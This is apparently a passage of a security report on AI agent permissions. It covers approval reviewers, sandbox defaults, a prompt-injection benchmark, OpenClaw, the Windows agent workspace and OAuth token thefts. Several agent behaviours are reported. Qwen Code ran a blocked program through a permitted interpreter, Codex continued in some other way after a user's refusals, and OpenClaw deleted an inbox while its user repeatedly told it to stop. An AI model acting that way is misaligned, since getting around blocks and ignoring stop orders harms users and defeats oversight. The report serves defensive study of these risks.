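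OpenAI reports that sessions with the reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. These figures are consistent if both kinds of session make the same number of requests and Codex resolves about half of the refusals on its own. If every refusal went to a person, sessions would stop only about 100 times less often. As with the approval rates of Claude Code's users, the 99% means little unless we know what share of the requests were dangerous.

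Holly could also weaken the arrangement with an allow rule. OpenAI warns against broad rules for commands such as `python`, because they can remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard. It recommends adding the few extra folders a task needs, so that fewer requests reach the reviewer.

### Which protections are on by default

The study Zhu and colleagues published in October 2026 covers far more products than the source-code study. They checked 27 harnesses they classed as open source and 13 closed ones for ten security mechanisms. Two researchers and three language models separately rated all 400 combinations of harness and mechanism, using documentation and source code. At least three of the five had to agree on a rating, and the researchers settled the 18 cases without a majority after discussion with a third colleague.

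A mechanism was confirmed to exist in 205 cases and to be absent in 83, while the other 112 remained unresolved. Of the 205 mechanisms, 109 were opt-in and 96 were active by default. Users could turn off 64 of those 96.

The 109 opt-in cases are easy to misread because one of the ten "mechanisms", auto-approve, removes a protection. It was opt-in in 26 of the 30 products that had it, which is the cautious default, whereas a new user starts without network isolation when that is opt-in. Excluding auto-approve, 83 of 175 confirmed protections (47%) were opt-in. Read-only mode was opt-in in 30 of 31 products, which is hardly surprising because people install these agents to change files. Excluding read-only mode as well, the share falls to 53 of 144 (37%).

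In these shares, an agent with few users counts as much as GitHub Copilot. The shares are also of little use for judging closed products, for which 69 of 130 ratings remained unresolved, compared with 43 of 270 for the others. The researchers couldn't settle any closed product's rating for filters against prompt injection. A product with an unresolved rating may still have the protection, but customers can't check.

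Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source, so the researchers used an unofficial copy recovered from a released package and counted Claude Code among the open-source harnesses. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on 14 August, about two weeks before the study's cutoff. If the recovered code predates that change, the 26 products counted as opt-in may include Claude Code when it no longer belongs there.

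### What auto-approve did in a benchmark

The same researchers tested nine of the mechanisms in six agents. Each of their 23 tasks gave the agent a legitimate coding job in an environment that also contained hostile material. Automatic checks recorded which parts of the job the agent completed and which of the attacker's aims succeeded. Where the agent allowed it, the researchers compared runs with each mechanism on and off, running each task ten times per setting. They ran 2,500 trials, each in its own container, and used the same model, GLM-5.2, for every agent.

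In the comparison runs for the auto-approve test, another model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the agents' permission requests according to fixed criteria, in place of a human. The percentages below are shares of checks passed, so an attack success of 50% means the attacker achieved half of its aims.

| Agent | Attack success with reviewer | Attack success with auto-approve | Task utility with reviewer | Task utility with auto-approve |
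|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 81.7% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Code | 43.3% | 100% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 3.3% | 100% | 94.6% | 96.9% |
| gptme | 45.0% | 100% | 66.9% | 97.7% |
| Qwen Code | 0% | 90.0% | 50.0% | 94.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.7% | 86.7% | 60.8% | 93.1% |
| All six | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |

Auto-approve made attacks much more successful overall, but how much it helped agents do their work varied widely. Qwen Code completed far more with it, presumably because the reviewer had been refusing many legitimate steps. In Gemini CLI, the reviewer stopped nearly every attack and utility was only 2.3 points lower than with auto-approve, so strict review can leave most useful work unaffected, at least on some tasks.

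Codex did badly even with the reviewer. This may be because it asks for approval only when an action would leave its sandbox, so the reviewer could not stop harmful actions inside the sandbox. If so, the result reflects a design that relies more on confinement than on approval prompts.

The stand-in reviewer probably makes approval prompts look safer than they are in practice, because it examined every request by the same criteria and couldn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, human testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. With reviewers like that, attack success might have been much closer to the auto-approve figure. A careful developer who knew the project, though, might have done better than the stand-in.

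The auto-approve figures also come from only two tasks, so the ten repetitions show how consistently the agents behaved on those tasks more than how they would behave on others. A different base model might have followed more or less of the hostile material. The test environment was always hostile, whereas most projects presumably aren't, so the 95.6% is not the chance that an ordinary session with auto-approve ends in harm.

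The researchers tested protections in the same way, with different tasks for each, so the rows below can't rank them.

| Protection | Attack success, off to on | Task utility, off to on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% to 0.8% | 90.9% to 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% to 0.8% | 69.8% to 35.8% |
| Path restriction | 95.0% to 46.9% | 81.6% to 81.9% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% to 1.3% | 94.6% to 99.8% |
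| List of permitted commands | 98.1% to 50.0% | 99.2% to 97.7% |

Network isolation almost eliminated the attacks but reduced utility by 24.5 points. Nearly all of the loss came from parts of the job that needed the network. On local code, the agents passed 437 of 480 checks without isolation and 436 with it. Isolation might therefore cause almost no loss for an offline job like editing Holly's thesis. Someone who installs packages all day would constantly notice the restriction and would have a good reason to switch the network on.

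Path restrictions vary widely in how well they stop attacks, so knowing that a product has one isn't enough. In Codex, whose path restriction is the operating-system sandbox, attack success fell from 100% to zero. In Claude Code it stayed at 97.5%. Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot have path restrictions that users can't switch off, yet attacks still succeeded 95% and 90% of the time. A restriction that covers an agent's file-editing tool but not the programs the agent starts would leave this kind of gap.

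Lists of permitted commands had the same weakness as Claude Code's allow rules. In one trial, Qwen Code's gate rejected a program, and the agent then ran it through a permitted Python interpreter.

### What practitioners say they allow

Neither study of harnesses recorded how people use these settings at work. *Let the Agent Do It?* gives some evidence from self-reports. The study interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. It recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views on agents may be over-represented.

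In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. In answer to a separate question, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher, since people may not notice or admit the change. Even as reported, the answers suggest that prompts often get less attention than their designers intended.

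About three-quarters of respondents also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. This suggests that sandboxes, besides preventing damage, give people a good reason to stop reading routine requests.

Of the respondents, 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root access, and 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. The limit on root access is easier to keep, because an agent in an ordinary account needs a password or some other special step to get root access. But Pi's tools can read sensitive data in the user's own files without asking, and so can most commands in Codex's standard sandbox. Someone who sincerely refuses to grant this access may therefore have already granted it by installing the program.

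One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in some other way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. It may have been harmless, but a prompt that names one command lets the user refuse that command but not forbid the result. In the survey, 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents can do or access.

Standing rules may not solve the problem either. The paper cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Participants mostly set their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until they were busiest.

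Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a larger survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April, suggests that most people kept some control over their agents. The share who used agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% a year earlier, but 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to the system.

That is compatible with Anthropic's finding that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions in June started in bypass mode. Anthropic counted sessions, so heavy users count for more, while Stack Overflow asked people about their habits across many products. "Autopilot" is also open to interpretation. A developer who approves every prompt without reading it could honestly answer "never", and so could one who skips the prompts but watches the screen. The survey was also taken before auto mode became Claude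 Code's default. After that change, a new user's agent could work with few permission prompts without the user having chosen this.

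## OpenClaw and assistants that run on the whole computer

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that spread quickly in early 2026. Coding agents mostly work in one project folder, but OpenClaw's owner can ask it to do almost anything on the computer, often by chat message from a phone. By default, it runs shell commands on that computer without requiring approval. By contrast, Microsoft's agent workspace in Windows gives each agent its own account and stays off until an administrator turns it on.

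### What OpenClaw can reach as installed

OpenClaw's central part is the gateway, a program that connects a language model to chat services. OpenClaw's README lists WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage among them. Suppose Holly installs the gateway on her laptop and connects WhatsApp. While she's out, she sends a message asking for the latest chapter of her thesis. The model proposes a command to find the file, the gateway runs the command, and the assistant sends her the chapter.

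According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the sandbox is off by default and commands run on the gateway's computer without approval prompts. If a user starts the gateway from their everyday account, each command has that user's full authority, like a script started from a shell. In May 2026 the project's security guide called this default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because OpenClaw expected one trusted person to control each gateway.

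The gateway also adds to what an intruder could find in Holly's account. It stores her WhatsApp login and transcripts of her conversations in her home directory, where any program that can read her files can read them. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains that the assistant can, by default, carry a request from one chat service to another, so a message typed in a browser can produce a post on Discord. If Holly pairs a Mac with the gateway, the assistant can also run commands there. Pairing requires her to approve the Mac once, but not to approve each command.

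A few limits apply even with these defaults. For example, the tool that applies patches can change files only in the assistant's workspace folder. But a shell command can change files anywhere in Holly's account, so this limit mainly protects against mistakes made with the patch tool.

The assistant can also change some of OpenClaw's settings. It sends each proposed change to a separate component, which checks whether the current session may make it. Under the default, which OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* calls full access, the component makes any permitted change without asking Holly. If the assistant follows instructions hidden in a web page, it could therefore change settings that affect later sessions too.

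### Who can give the assistant orders

OpenClaw's *Security* claims that the program "ships with conservative defaults". That is a fair description of the limits on who can contact the assistant. The gateway normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. On most chat services, a stranger who writes to the assistant gets a pairing code, and the assistant ignores the message until Holly approves the sender. In group chats, it responds only in groups she has listed, and usually only when somebody mentions it.

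These checks matter because everyone who can instruct the assistant shares its authority. If Holly approves her supervisor as a sender, he can ask the assistant for her private key even though he has no account on her laptop. The model might refuse, but the operating system will let the assistant read the key. In Hardy's story, the user exploited the compiler's authority in much the same way to overwrite Tymshare's billing file.

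Checking senders doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the hostile text can arrive in an email or web page that Holly herself asks the assistant to read. The project usually closes reports of prompt injection unless they also show a way past its authentication, permission rules or sandbox. Microsoft similarly said that User Account Control prompts were not a security boundary. But when the sandbox is off and commands run without asking for approval, an attacker has very little to get past.

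Holly can turn on the sandbox, which usually runs the assistant's tools in a container, where they have no network access and use a separate workspace instead of her files. If she tries to share more folders with the container, OpenClaw refuses some that often hold credentials, including the usual folder for private keys. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* notes that the gateway stays outside the sandbox and that the owner can exempt particular tools. The assistant can't install software without a network connection, so Holly has a reason to loosen the limits soon after she sets them.

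An intermediate setting puts group chats in a sandbox but leaves Holly's main chat running directly on the computer. This protects her better from other people's requests than from a hostile document she asks the assistant to summarise.

### How the defaults changed during 2026

OpenClaw's developers tightened some defaults and loosened others, but the defaults for running commands ended up looser.

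| When | What changed by default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| While the project was called Clawdbot | Commands on the computer went from refused to allowed if on a list, with a prompt for others | Looser |
| Early March | New installations lost the broad file and command tools | Tighter |
| Probably later in March | New installations got those tools back | Looser |
| End of March, in a test version | Add-on installations failed if a scan found critical problems | Tighter |
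| April | Commands on the computer ran without prompts | Looser |
| By July | If a command needed approval and nobody could answer, OpenClaw refused it | Tighter |
| September | Agents could read other agents' conversations on the same gateway | Looser |
| By October | OpenClaw no longer had built-in blocking of dangerous add-on code | Looser |

The reversal in March shows the pressure on developers to let the assistant act by default. CoClaw (2026), an unofficial site about the project, dates the restriction to version 2026.3.2 on 3 March. It says OpenClaw's appeal until then was "you ask, it acts", and it still links to a troubleshooting page for assistants that only chat after an update. When OpenClaw changed the default back, the release note called this a fix "restoring file/runtime tools". In July 2022, Microsoft also withdrew its macro block after complaints, but it restored the block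 within weeks.

The April change went further. An earlier version of OpenClaw had asked before running any command that wasn't on the owner's list. According to the notes for version 2026.4.2, commands would now run without approval by default, which the developers call "YOLO mode" (OpenClaw (2026)). Later that month, the developers found that a safety check on scripts was still rejecting some commands in this mode, and they stopped applying it there.

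By the end of May, the developers were offering an alternative, an optional auto mode modelled on the reviewer in Codex and described in OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*. Commands on the owner's list run immediately. Any other command goes to a reviewer model, along with the working directory and a few technical details. The reviewer can let the command run once if the risk is low, and otherwise OpenClaw asks the owner. The reviewer doesn't receive the files that a command uses, so it would have the same difficulty with `make clean` as Claude Code's classifier.

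In the post, the developers conceded that YOLO mode is "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use" but added, "We are not changing the default today." They said they might change it if auto mode proved useful. In October, full access was still the default for anyone who had set neither permissions nor a sandbox. By November, OpenClaw's documentation recommended auto mode for coding agents, and the reviewer could approve medium-risk commands too.

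### A deleted inbox, a sandbox flaw and add-ons

In February 2026 Willison quoted a user who had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete their inbox. In a screenshot, the user repeatedly tells the assistant to stop while it runs commands that delete emails in bulk. The user couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was working on.

The harm in this case came from the agent's broad authority, with no sign of a software flaw or a malicious add-on. The user's instruction was only text in a conversation, which a model can fail to follow. An approval check in the harness would have blocked each deletion until the user answered, whatever the model decided. The incident happened before OpenClaw stopped asking for approval by default in April, so that change didn't cause it. It isn't clear which settings the user had chosen.

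A software flaw caused the second problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-42434* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, describes a way for an agent in OpenClaw's sandbox to run commands outside it. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10 and lists as affected the versions from 2026.4.5 up to, but not including, 2026.4.10, which fixed it. It does not report an actual attack. The flaw mattered only to people who had turned the sandbox on, since everyone else's commands already ran outside it.

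Malicious add-ons are a separate danger because they don't need to mislead the model. An OpenClaw plugin runs inside the gateway's process, so it can use the stored chat logins and open Holly's files as soon as it starts. At the end of March, a test version of OpenClaw (2026) began to block installations by default when a scan of the add-on's code found critical problems, which would have stopped some of these plugins. By October, OpenClaw instead warned the owner before installing from a new outside source, and it treated packages from ClawHub, the project's add-on registry, as trusted. Unless Holly adds a stricter check, which OpenClaw still allows, she depends largely on the registry to catch a bad plugin before she installs it.

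### Where companies advise people to run it

Companies that have published advice on OpenClaw tend to recommend confining it. Auth0, which sells login software, advises running it in a virtual machine, a container or another disposable environment, with access to one project folder. It warns users not to share their private keys, their password manager or their whole Documents folder just because it's convenient. OpenClaw's own guide recommends that an assistant shared by a company's staff have a dedicated machine or container, with its own user account and browser profile, and no personal Apple or Google account.

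Docker and the chip company NVIDIA offer products for this. Docker has a guide to running OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes with a model on the same computer. Confinement can take extra work. In this case, OpenClaw's programming platform did not use the sandbox's network settings, so Docker wrote a script of about 20 lines to connect the assistant to the model.

NVIDIA's (2026) NemoClaw package limits OpenClaw's access to files and the network. When the assistant tries to contact a server that isn't on the approved list, NemoClaw holds the request and asks the owner. The starting list includes GitHub and Telegram because an assistant needs some services to be useful, but an assistant with an account on either one can also use it to send data out.

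Running the assistant on a separate machine protects the files on Holly's laptop, but not the online accounts she connects to it. An assistant on a spare computer can still delete her whole inbox if she gives it access to her email.

### Microsoft's separate account for agents

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) announced the agent workspace. The first agent to use it was Copilot Actions, an experimental assistant that clicks, types and scrolls in ordinary applications. The workspace gives each agent a standard Windows account without administrator rights, so when the agent opens a file, Windows checks the agent's permissions rather than Holly's. The operating system can't make that distinction for a program that Holly starts from a shell.

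The agent works in its own Windows session, with its own desktop, while Holly continues on hers. Windows treats the agent as another user. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists a known issue in which Windows warns people who try to shut down that "Someone else is still using this PC."

The agent's account can still use any application installed for all users and any folder open to all of them. It can also get read and write access to six of Holly's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on was enough to give agents this access, as Windows Latest (2025) pointed out in November. Microsoft added a consent step in versions documented that December. When an agent requests access to the folders, Windows now asks Holly whether to always allow it, ask every time, or never allow it.

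Holly's choice applies to all six folders together. If she lets an agent into Documents to format her thesis, it can also change her photographs. Her private key and her browser's login cookies are safer because they normally sit elsewhere in her profile. Windows Latest adds that Microsoft uses file permissions to keep the agent from exceeding the authority of the user who enabled it. Access to the six folders is much less than full user authority, but it includes most of what Holly would hate to lose.

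Windows Sandbox, an older feature, is stricter. It starts a separate copy of Windows that has no access to personal files, and it deletes everything in that copy when the user closes it. It is therefore useful for trying a suspicious program but poorly suited to an assistant that organises Holly's documents.

The agent workspace is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, but doing so turns it on for every user of the computer. Microsoft began a gradual release to Windows Insiders, who test early versions, in November 2025. In June 2026 its support page still described the feature as a preview, and the last update it listed was from December.

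### The comparison with macro warnings

Microsoft's support page for the agents warns that AI models "may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs". It also warns that malicious text in a document or on screen can override an agent's instructions and lead to stolen data or installed malware. Microsoft recommends that people understand these risks before they turn the feature on.

Some security critics compared this with Microsoft's decades of warnings about Office macros. Those warnings gave people little basis for a decision, and people using agents face the same difficulty. Holly may know that a bibliography could contain hidden instructions and still be unable to find them, and if she could check every file herself, she would have less need for an agent.

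Microsoft's response did little to answer the critics. The technology site Ars Technica asked how people should keep their devices from being compromised, and Microsoft declined to give details, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Warns Its Windows AI Feature Brings Data Theft and Malware Risks*.

The comparison with macros fits the warning better than the design behind it. Clicking Enable Content gave a macro access to the user's whole account, but turning on the agent workspace gives an agent a separate account with access to a limited set of folders. Macros also came with Office, while an administrator has to find the agent setting and turn it on. The critics' point will be stronger if Microsoft turns the workspace on for everyone and people learn to choose "Allow Always" without reading the request.

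### The three questions for both designs

On a new Windows computer, an agent in the workspace can do nothing until an administrator turns the feature on. The table's answers for Windows describe what happens after that.

| | OpenClaw, October 2026 | Windows agent workspace, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What could it do? | Anything the account running the gateway can, and send messages through connected chat services | Use shared applications and folders, and six of the user's folders if the user agrees |
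| What may it do without asking? | Almost all of that | Work on its own desktop with what all users share |
| What do users allow after some months? | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenClaw is closer to a shell than any major coding agent is by default, because it runs commands under Holly's account without a sandbox or an approval prompt. Pi comes closest among the coding agents, but it doesn't take requests from WhatsApp. Unlike a shell, which waits for its user to type something, OpenClaw can act on a message from anyone Holly has approved, or on text in a page it reads.

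Neither project has published the figures needed to answer the third question. In the Windows design, the obvious way for permissions to grow is for people to tire of the folder requests and grant access permanently. OpenClaw shows its owners few prompts, but they can still widen its reach by connecting another chat service, pairing another computer or installing another plugin. They can reduce it by turning on the sandbox or auto mode.

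## OAuth grants that give agents standing access to accounts

Assistants that can reach Holly's email from any computer mostly do so through OAuth, a standard that lets an online service give an application access to part of a user's account without the user sharing a password. The service checks every request, so an OAuth grant can be much narrower than the authority of a program started from a shell. In practice, many grants are broad, and they usually remain valid long after the task that prompted them is finished.

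### From one email to the whole mailbox

Suppose Holly asks a web-based assistant to find the email in which her examiner suggested a date for her thesis defence. She uses Gmail and hasn't connected it yet, so the following happens:

1. The assistant sends her browser to Google with the assistant's own identifier and a list of OAuth scopes, which are named sets of operations. Here it requests one scope, for reading Gmail.
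2. Google confirms who she is and shows a consent screen that names the assistant and describes the access.
3. Holly agrees, and Google sends her browser back to the assistant with a short-lived code.
4. The assistant's server exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that works like a temporary key. Google's usually last about an hour. If the assistant requested access for times when Holly is away, it also gets a refresh token.
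5. The server sends the access token with each request. Gmail checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the operation.
6. When the access token expires, the server uses the refresh token to get another, without involving Holly.

At the check in step 5, Gmail would accept a request for Holly's old bank statements as readily as one for the examiner's email, because the scope covers every message in the account. The assistant keeps this access after it has found the date, until someone revokes it or the refresh token expires, which at Google happens after six months without use.

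The application keeps these tokens on its own servers, according to Agarwal's *What the Vercel Context AI Incident Means for You*. Anyone who copies them can read Holly's email without her password or her laptop. *The Vercel Breach* (2026), by the security company Trend Micro, adds that such tokens survive a password change and that people rarely review them after the first approval. However, changing a Google password cancels refresh tokens that include Gmail scopes.

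Permission to read email can also give access to other accounts. A thief with the token could ask a web host to reset Holly's password and then read the reset link in her inbox. Anyone can email her, so an attacker could also send a message containing a prompt injection, which the assistant may open during a search.

### Why grants come out broad

Holly can't grant access to one email because Gmail has no general scope for the results of one search. It has a scope limited to message headers, such as the sender and subject, but an application with only that scope can't search the mailbox. The assistant would have to download all the headers and look through them itself, and it still couldn't read the date in the body of the message. Gmail add-ons, which run beside an open message, can get access to that message alone, but Holly has to find it first.

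*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) points out that a user who wants an agent to add one calendar event has to give it access to the entire calendar interface. The agent could then change or delete other events, and if asked to find room for a meeting, it might delete one. Many services separate reading from writing, so the paper goes too far in describing current agent systems as "all-or-nothing". But that separation doesn't help the user if adding an event requires the scope that also allows deletion.

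Developers have their own reasons to request broad access at the start. If the assistant can only read email and Holly later wants it to send a reply, it has to take her back to the consent screen, where some users will give up. Its developers can't predict what she will ask for next any better than a shell's developers can. Google's policy forbids developers from requesting access for features they haven't built yet, but the developers of a general assistant can present almost anything as a current feature.

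Many consent screens only let users accept all the requested permissions or cancel. Google shows separate checkboxes when an application requests several kinds of access, so Holly could allow access to her email but not her calendar. She still can't limit the email access to one message, and the application may not work if she leaves a box unchecked.

A company administrator can approve an application for every employee. This spares employees a decision they may be badly placed to make, but the approved scopes have to be broad enough for the employee who needs the most access. Companies also connect shared systems, such as customer records, through a single integration, so one grant can expose information about thousands of people who never saw a consent screen.

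### What researchers have measured

The excess is easiest to see in a single connector. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It connects through a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting models to tools. The user supplies a classic personal access token, which has scopes, as an OAuth grant does, but is created by hand on GitHub's website instead of through a consent screen.

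The `repo` scope gives the agent roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues requires two read-only tools in that repository. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A newer kind of GitHub token, restricted to reading the one repository, would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that could involve a different repository.

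Wider measurements exist, but they cover related problems. Parkinson and colleagues cite three:

| Finding | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Identities used 1% of their permissions | One vendor's customers across several cloud services |
| 99.8% had more privilege than they needed | 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub |
| 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases | 544 test scenarios in which a weaker tool would have been enough |

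None of the three counts the excess scopes in agents' OAuth connections. The first two show that people leave unneeded permissions in place when nothing goes wrong, which is plausible for agents too. The third suggests that agents will use some of the excess if they have it. Estimating how much mailbox or calendar access goes unused would require records from the services, which can compare the scopes on each token with the requests made under it.

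### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. In August 2025 an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many of these companies. A Google analyst estimated that over 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

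Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, to investigate. According to the findings on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud servers and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. In September CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. In its final summary, Mandiant says the intruder used GitHub personal access tokens to search for secrets, but not how the intruder obtained those tokens.

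*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder exported records in bulk, then searched them for passwords and for keys to other online services. Salesforce accepted the intruder's tokens because they were valid, so the thefts did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce itself.

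Cloudflare (2025), a company that runs internet infrastructure, published an unusually detailed account of its own loss:

| Date in August 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The intruder logged in with the Drift integration's credential and listed every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce system |
| 13–14 | The intruder studied how support cases were organised and counted accounts, contacts and users |
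| 16 | The intruder counted the support cases |
| 17 | The intruder exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job |
| 20 | Salesloft cancelled the connections between Drift and Salesforce |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare |

Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support requests, but some had pasted them in anyway. In the stolen text, the company found 104 of its own API tokens, which let programs control Cloudflare services. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

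Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the token theft. Attackers had taken Cloudflare's data three days earlier, so cancelling the tokens could only prevent further theft.

Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare doesn't list the integration's permissions, but they evidently included reading every support case. A chatbot that passes on messages could probably manage with permission to create records and read the ones it created. With only those permissions, the intruder could have stolen recent enquiries but not the archive of cases, and probably not most of the 104 tokens. If staff also relied on Drift to recognise returning customers, it would have needed to read names and contact details, but hardly the full text of old support conversations. Cloudflare now advises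 companies to give each outside application the minimum access it needs and not to connect vendors through administrator accounts.

The email connections show how a smaller grant can limit a breach. The intruder also stole tokens for the Drift Email feature and used them on 9 August to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that these tokens could open only the mailboxes connected to Drift, not others at the same company. At the software company Elastic, only one email account was exposed.

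Other companies were protected by limits on where a token works. The login company Okta reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that somebody tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system and failed because the request came from an unauthorised internet address. Salesloft had published the addresses that Drift used, so its other customers could have applied the same restriction. Okta admits that setting up the restriction took significant effort and that many online services don't offer it.

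Okta also recommends DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key held by the application. The application must prove with each request that it has the key, so a copied token is useless on its own. This would have stopped the Drift thefts only if the intruder had not also taken the keys. An intruder who breaks into the server that stores the tokens may well find the keys there too, unless the company keeps them in separate hardware.

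From late October 2025, attackers also stole tokens from Gainsight, another application that companies connect to Salesforce, and used them against an undisclosed number of organisations, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*.

The attackers did not need to mislead a model in either theft. In the Drift case, the intruder took the tokens and contacted Salesforce directly, so customers would have lost their data even if Drift's chatbot had resisted every prompt injection.

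### Context.ai and Vercel

In 2026 an OAuth grant to an AI assistant led to a break-in at Vercel, a web hosting company that wasn't a customer of the assistant's maker, Context.ai. Context.ai had released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents could build presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let them act in their other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

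Trend Micro traces the break-in to about February, when malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. In March the attacker entered Context.ai's cloud servers and copied users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai says it detected and stopped this intrusion, brought in investigators, informed one affected customer and shut the servers down. Shutting down a server doesn't cancel tokens already copied from it, and Context.ai learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken some.

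The attacker used one of these tokens to get into the Vercel employee's Google account. Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over that account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and then reached internal systems that held customers' environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. Vercel hasn't disclosed exactly how the attacker got from the Google account to its systems. Possible routes include reset links, passwords in old emails and shared logins.

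Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive to restrict who could read it, and the attacker apparently obtained only unmarked variables. Trend Micro points out that the mark was off by default, so a database password saved without changing the setting got the weaker protection. Soon after the attack, Vercel improved the page where customers manage variables, but as of 21 April it hadn't changed the default.

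The incident seems to have affected a limited number of customers, though Vercel hadn't published a figure by then. Trend Micro at first described a 22-month intrusion that exposed the whole platform, but later corrected this to about two months and a subset of customers. One customer said OpenAI had warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the incident, about a leaked key that he kept only in Vercel. Nobody has confirmed his claim.

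A narrower grant might well have stopped the attack at the Google account. An assistant that builds presentations can use a Google Drive scope that covers only files it creates or the user picks for it. A thief with that token could have read some slides but not the employee's email. The later steps remain undisclosed, so it isn't certain that email was the way in. Vercel could also have blocked the grant through its Google Workspace settings, which, according to Context.ai, appear to have let employees give outside applications such broad access.

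### What services enforce and what they advise

Google divides the scopes for its services by risk and puts most Gmail scopes, including the one for reading messages, in the highest category, "restricted". A public application that requests these scopes must pass a Google review, in which the developer explains why it needs each one. If the application sends restricted data through its own servers, as a web-based assistant does, an approved outside assessor must also test its security every year. Until Google approves the application, users see a warning and only 100 can connect.

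The review is compulsory, but it examines the application, not its individual requests. Once Google approves Holly's assistant, the assistant can read her whole mailbox for any purpose its published terms allow. Google exempts applications that people write for themselves or use only within their own company, so someone who sets up OpenClaw at home and registers a private connection to Gmail could give it access to their entire mailbox without a review.

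Administrators of Google Workspace can block outside applications, approve particular ones, or keep unapproved ones from using riskier scopes. Google enforces these settings even if an employee clicks "Allow". Companies don't have to restrict anything, though, and the Vercel case suggests what can happen when they don't. An approved list may exclude an unknown assistant, but it does little if attackers steal an approved assistant's tokens.

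The MCP specification of November 2025 covers connections between agents and tool servers. It recommends that an agent's software begin with few scopes and request more when needed:

1. The software connects with the scopes that the server names for basic use.
2. If the agent later tries something that these scopes don't cover, the server refuses and names the scopes it requires.
3. The software takes the user back to a consent screen for the additional scopes.
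4. If the user agrees, the software gets a new token and tries again.

If a server followed this advice, Holly's assistant could search her email on Monday but would need her consent to send a reply on Tuesday. The specification says only that software "should" take these steps. If the server names no scopes in its first reply, the software is supposed to request every scope on the server's general list. The accompanying security guidance warns developers against putting everything they offer on that list, but if a careless developer did so anyway, Holly would see one long request at the start.

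A few rules are mandatory. For example, a server must reject tokens issued for a different server, and it must not pass a token it receives on to another service. These rules bind only developers who follow the specification, and support for authorization is optional. Under the specification, tool servers that run on the user's own computer should instead take their credentials from the environment, much as programs started from a shell do.

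| Measure | What is enforced | What is left to choice |
|---|---|---|
| Google's restricted-scope review | Public applications need approval | How much of the mailbox an approved application reads |
| Google Workspace controls | Blocked applications can't get access | Whether the company blocks any |
| Address limits in Salesforce | Requests from other addresses fail | Whether the company sets them up |
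| MCP's step-by-step scopes | A server can refuse what a token doesn't cover | Whether developers start small or divide scopes finely |

Even careful use of MCP scopes may not reduce the server's authority. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, the GitHub server holds a token that covers every repository. An attacker who takes over the server gets that token, even if Holly's agent has permission to use only two of the server's tools.

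### Finer and shorter permissions

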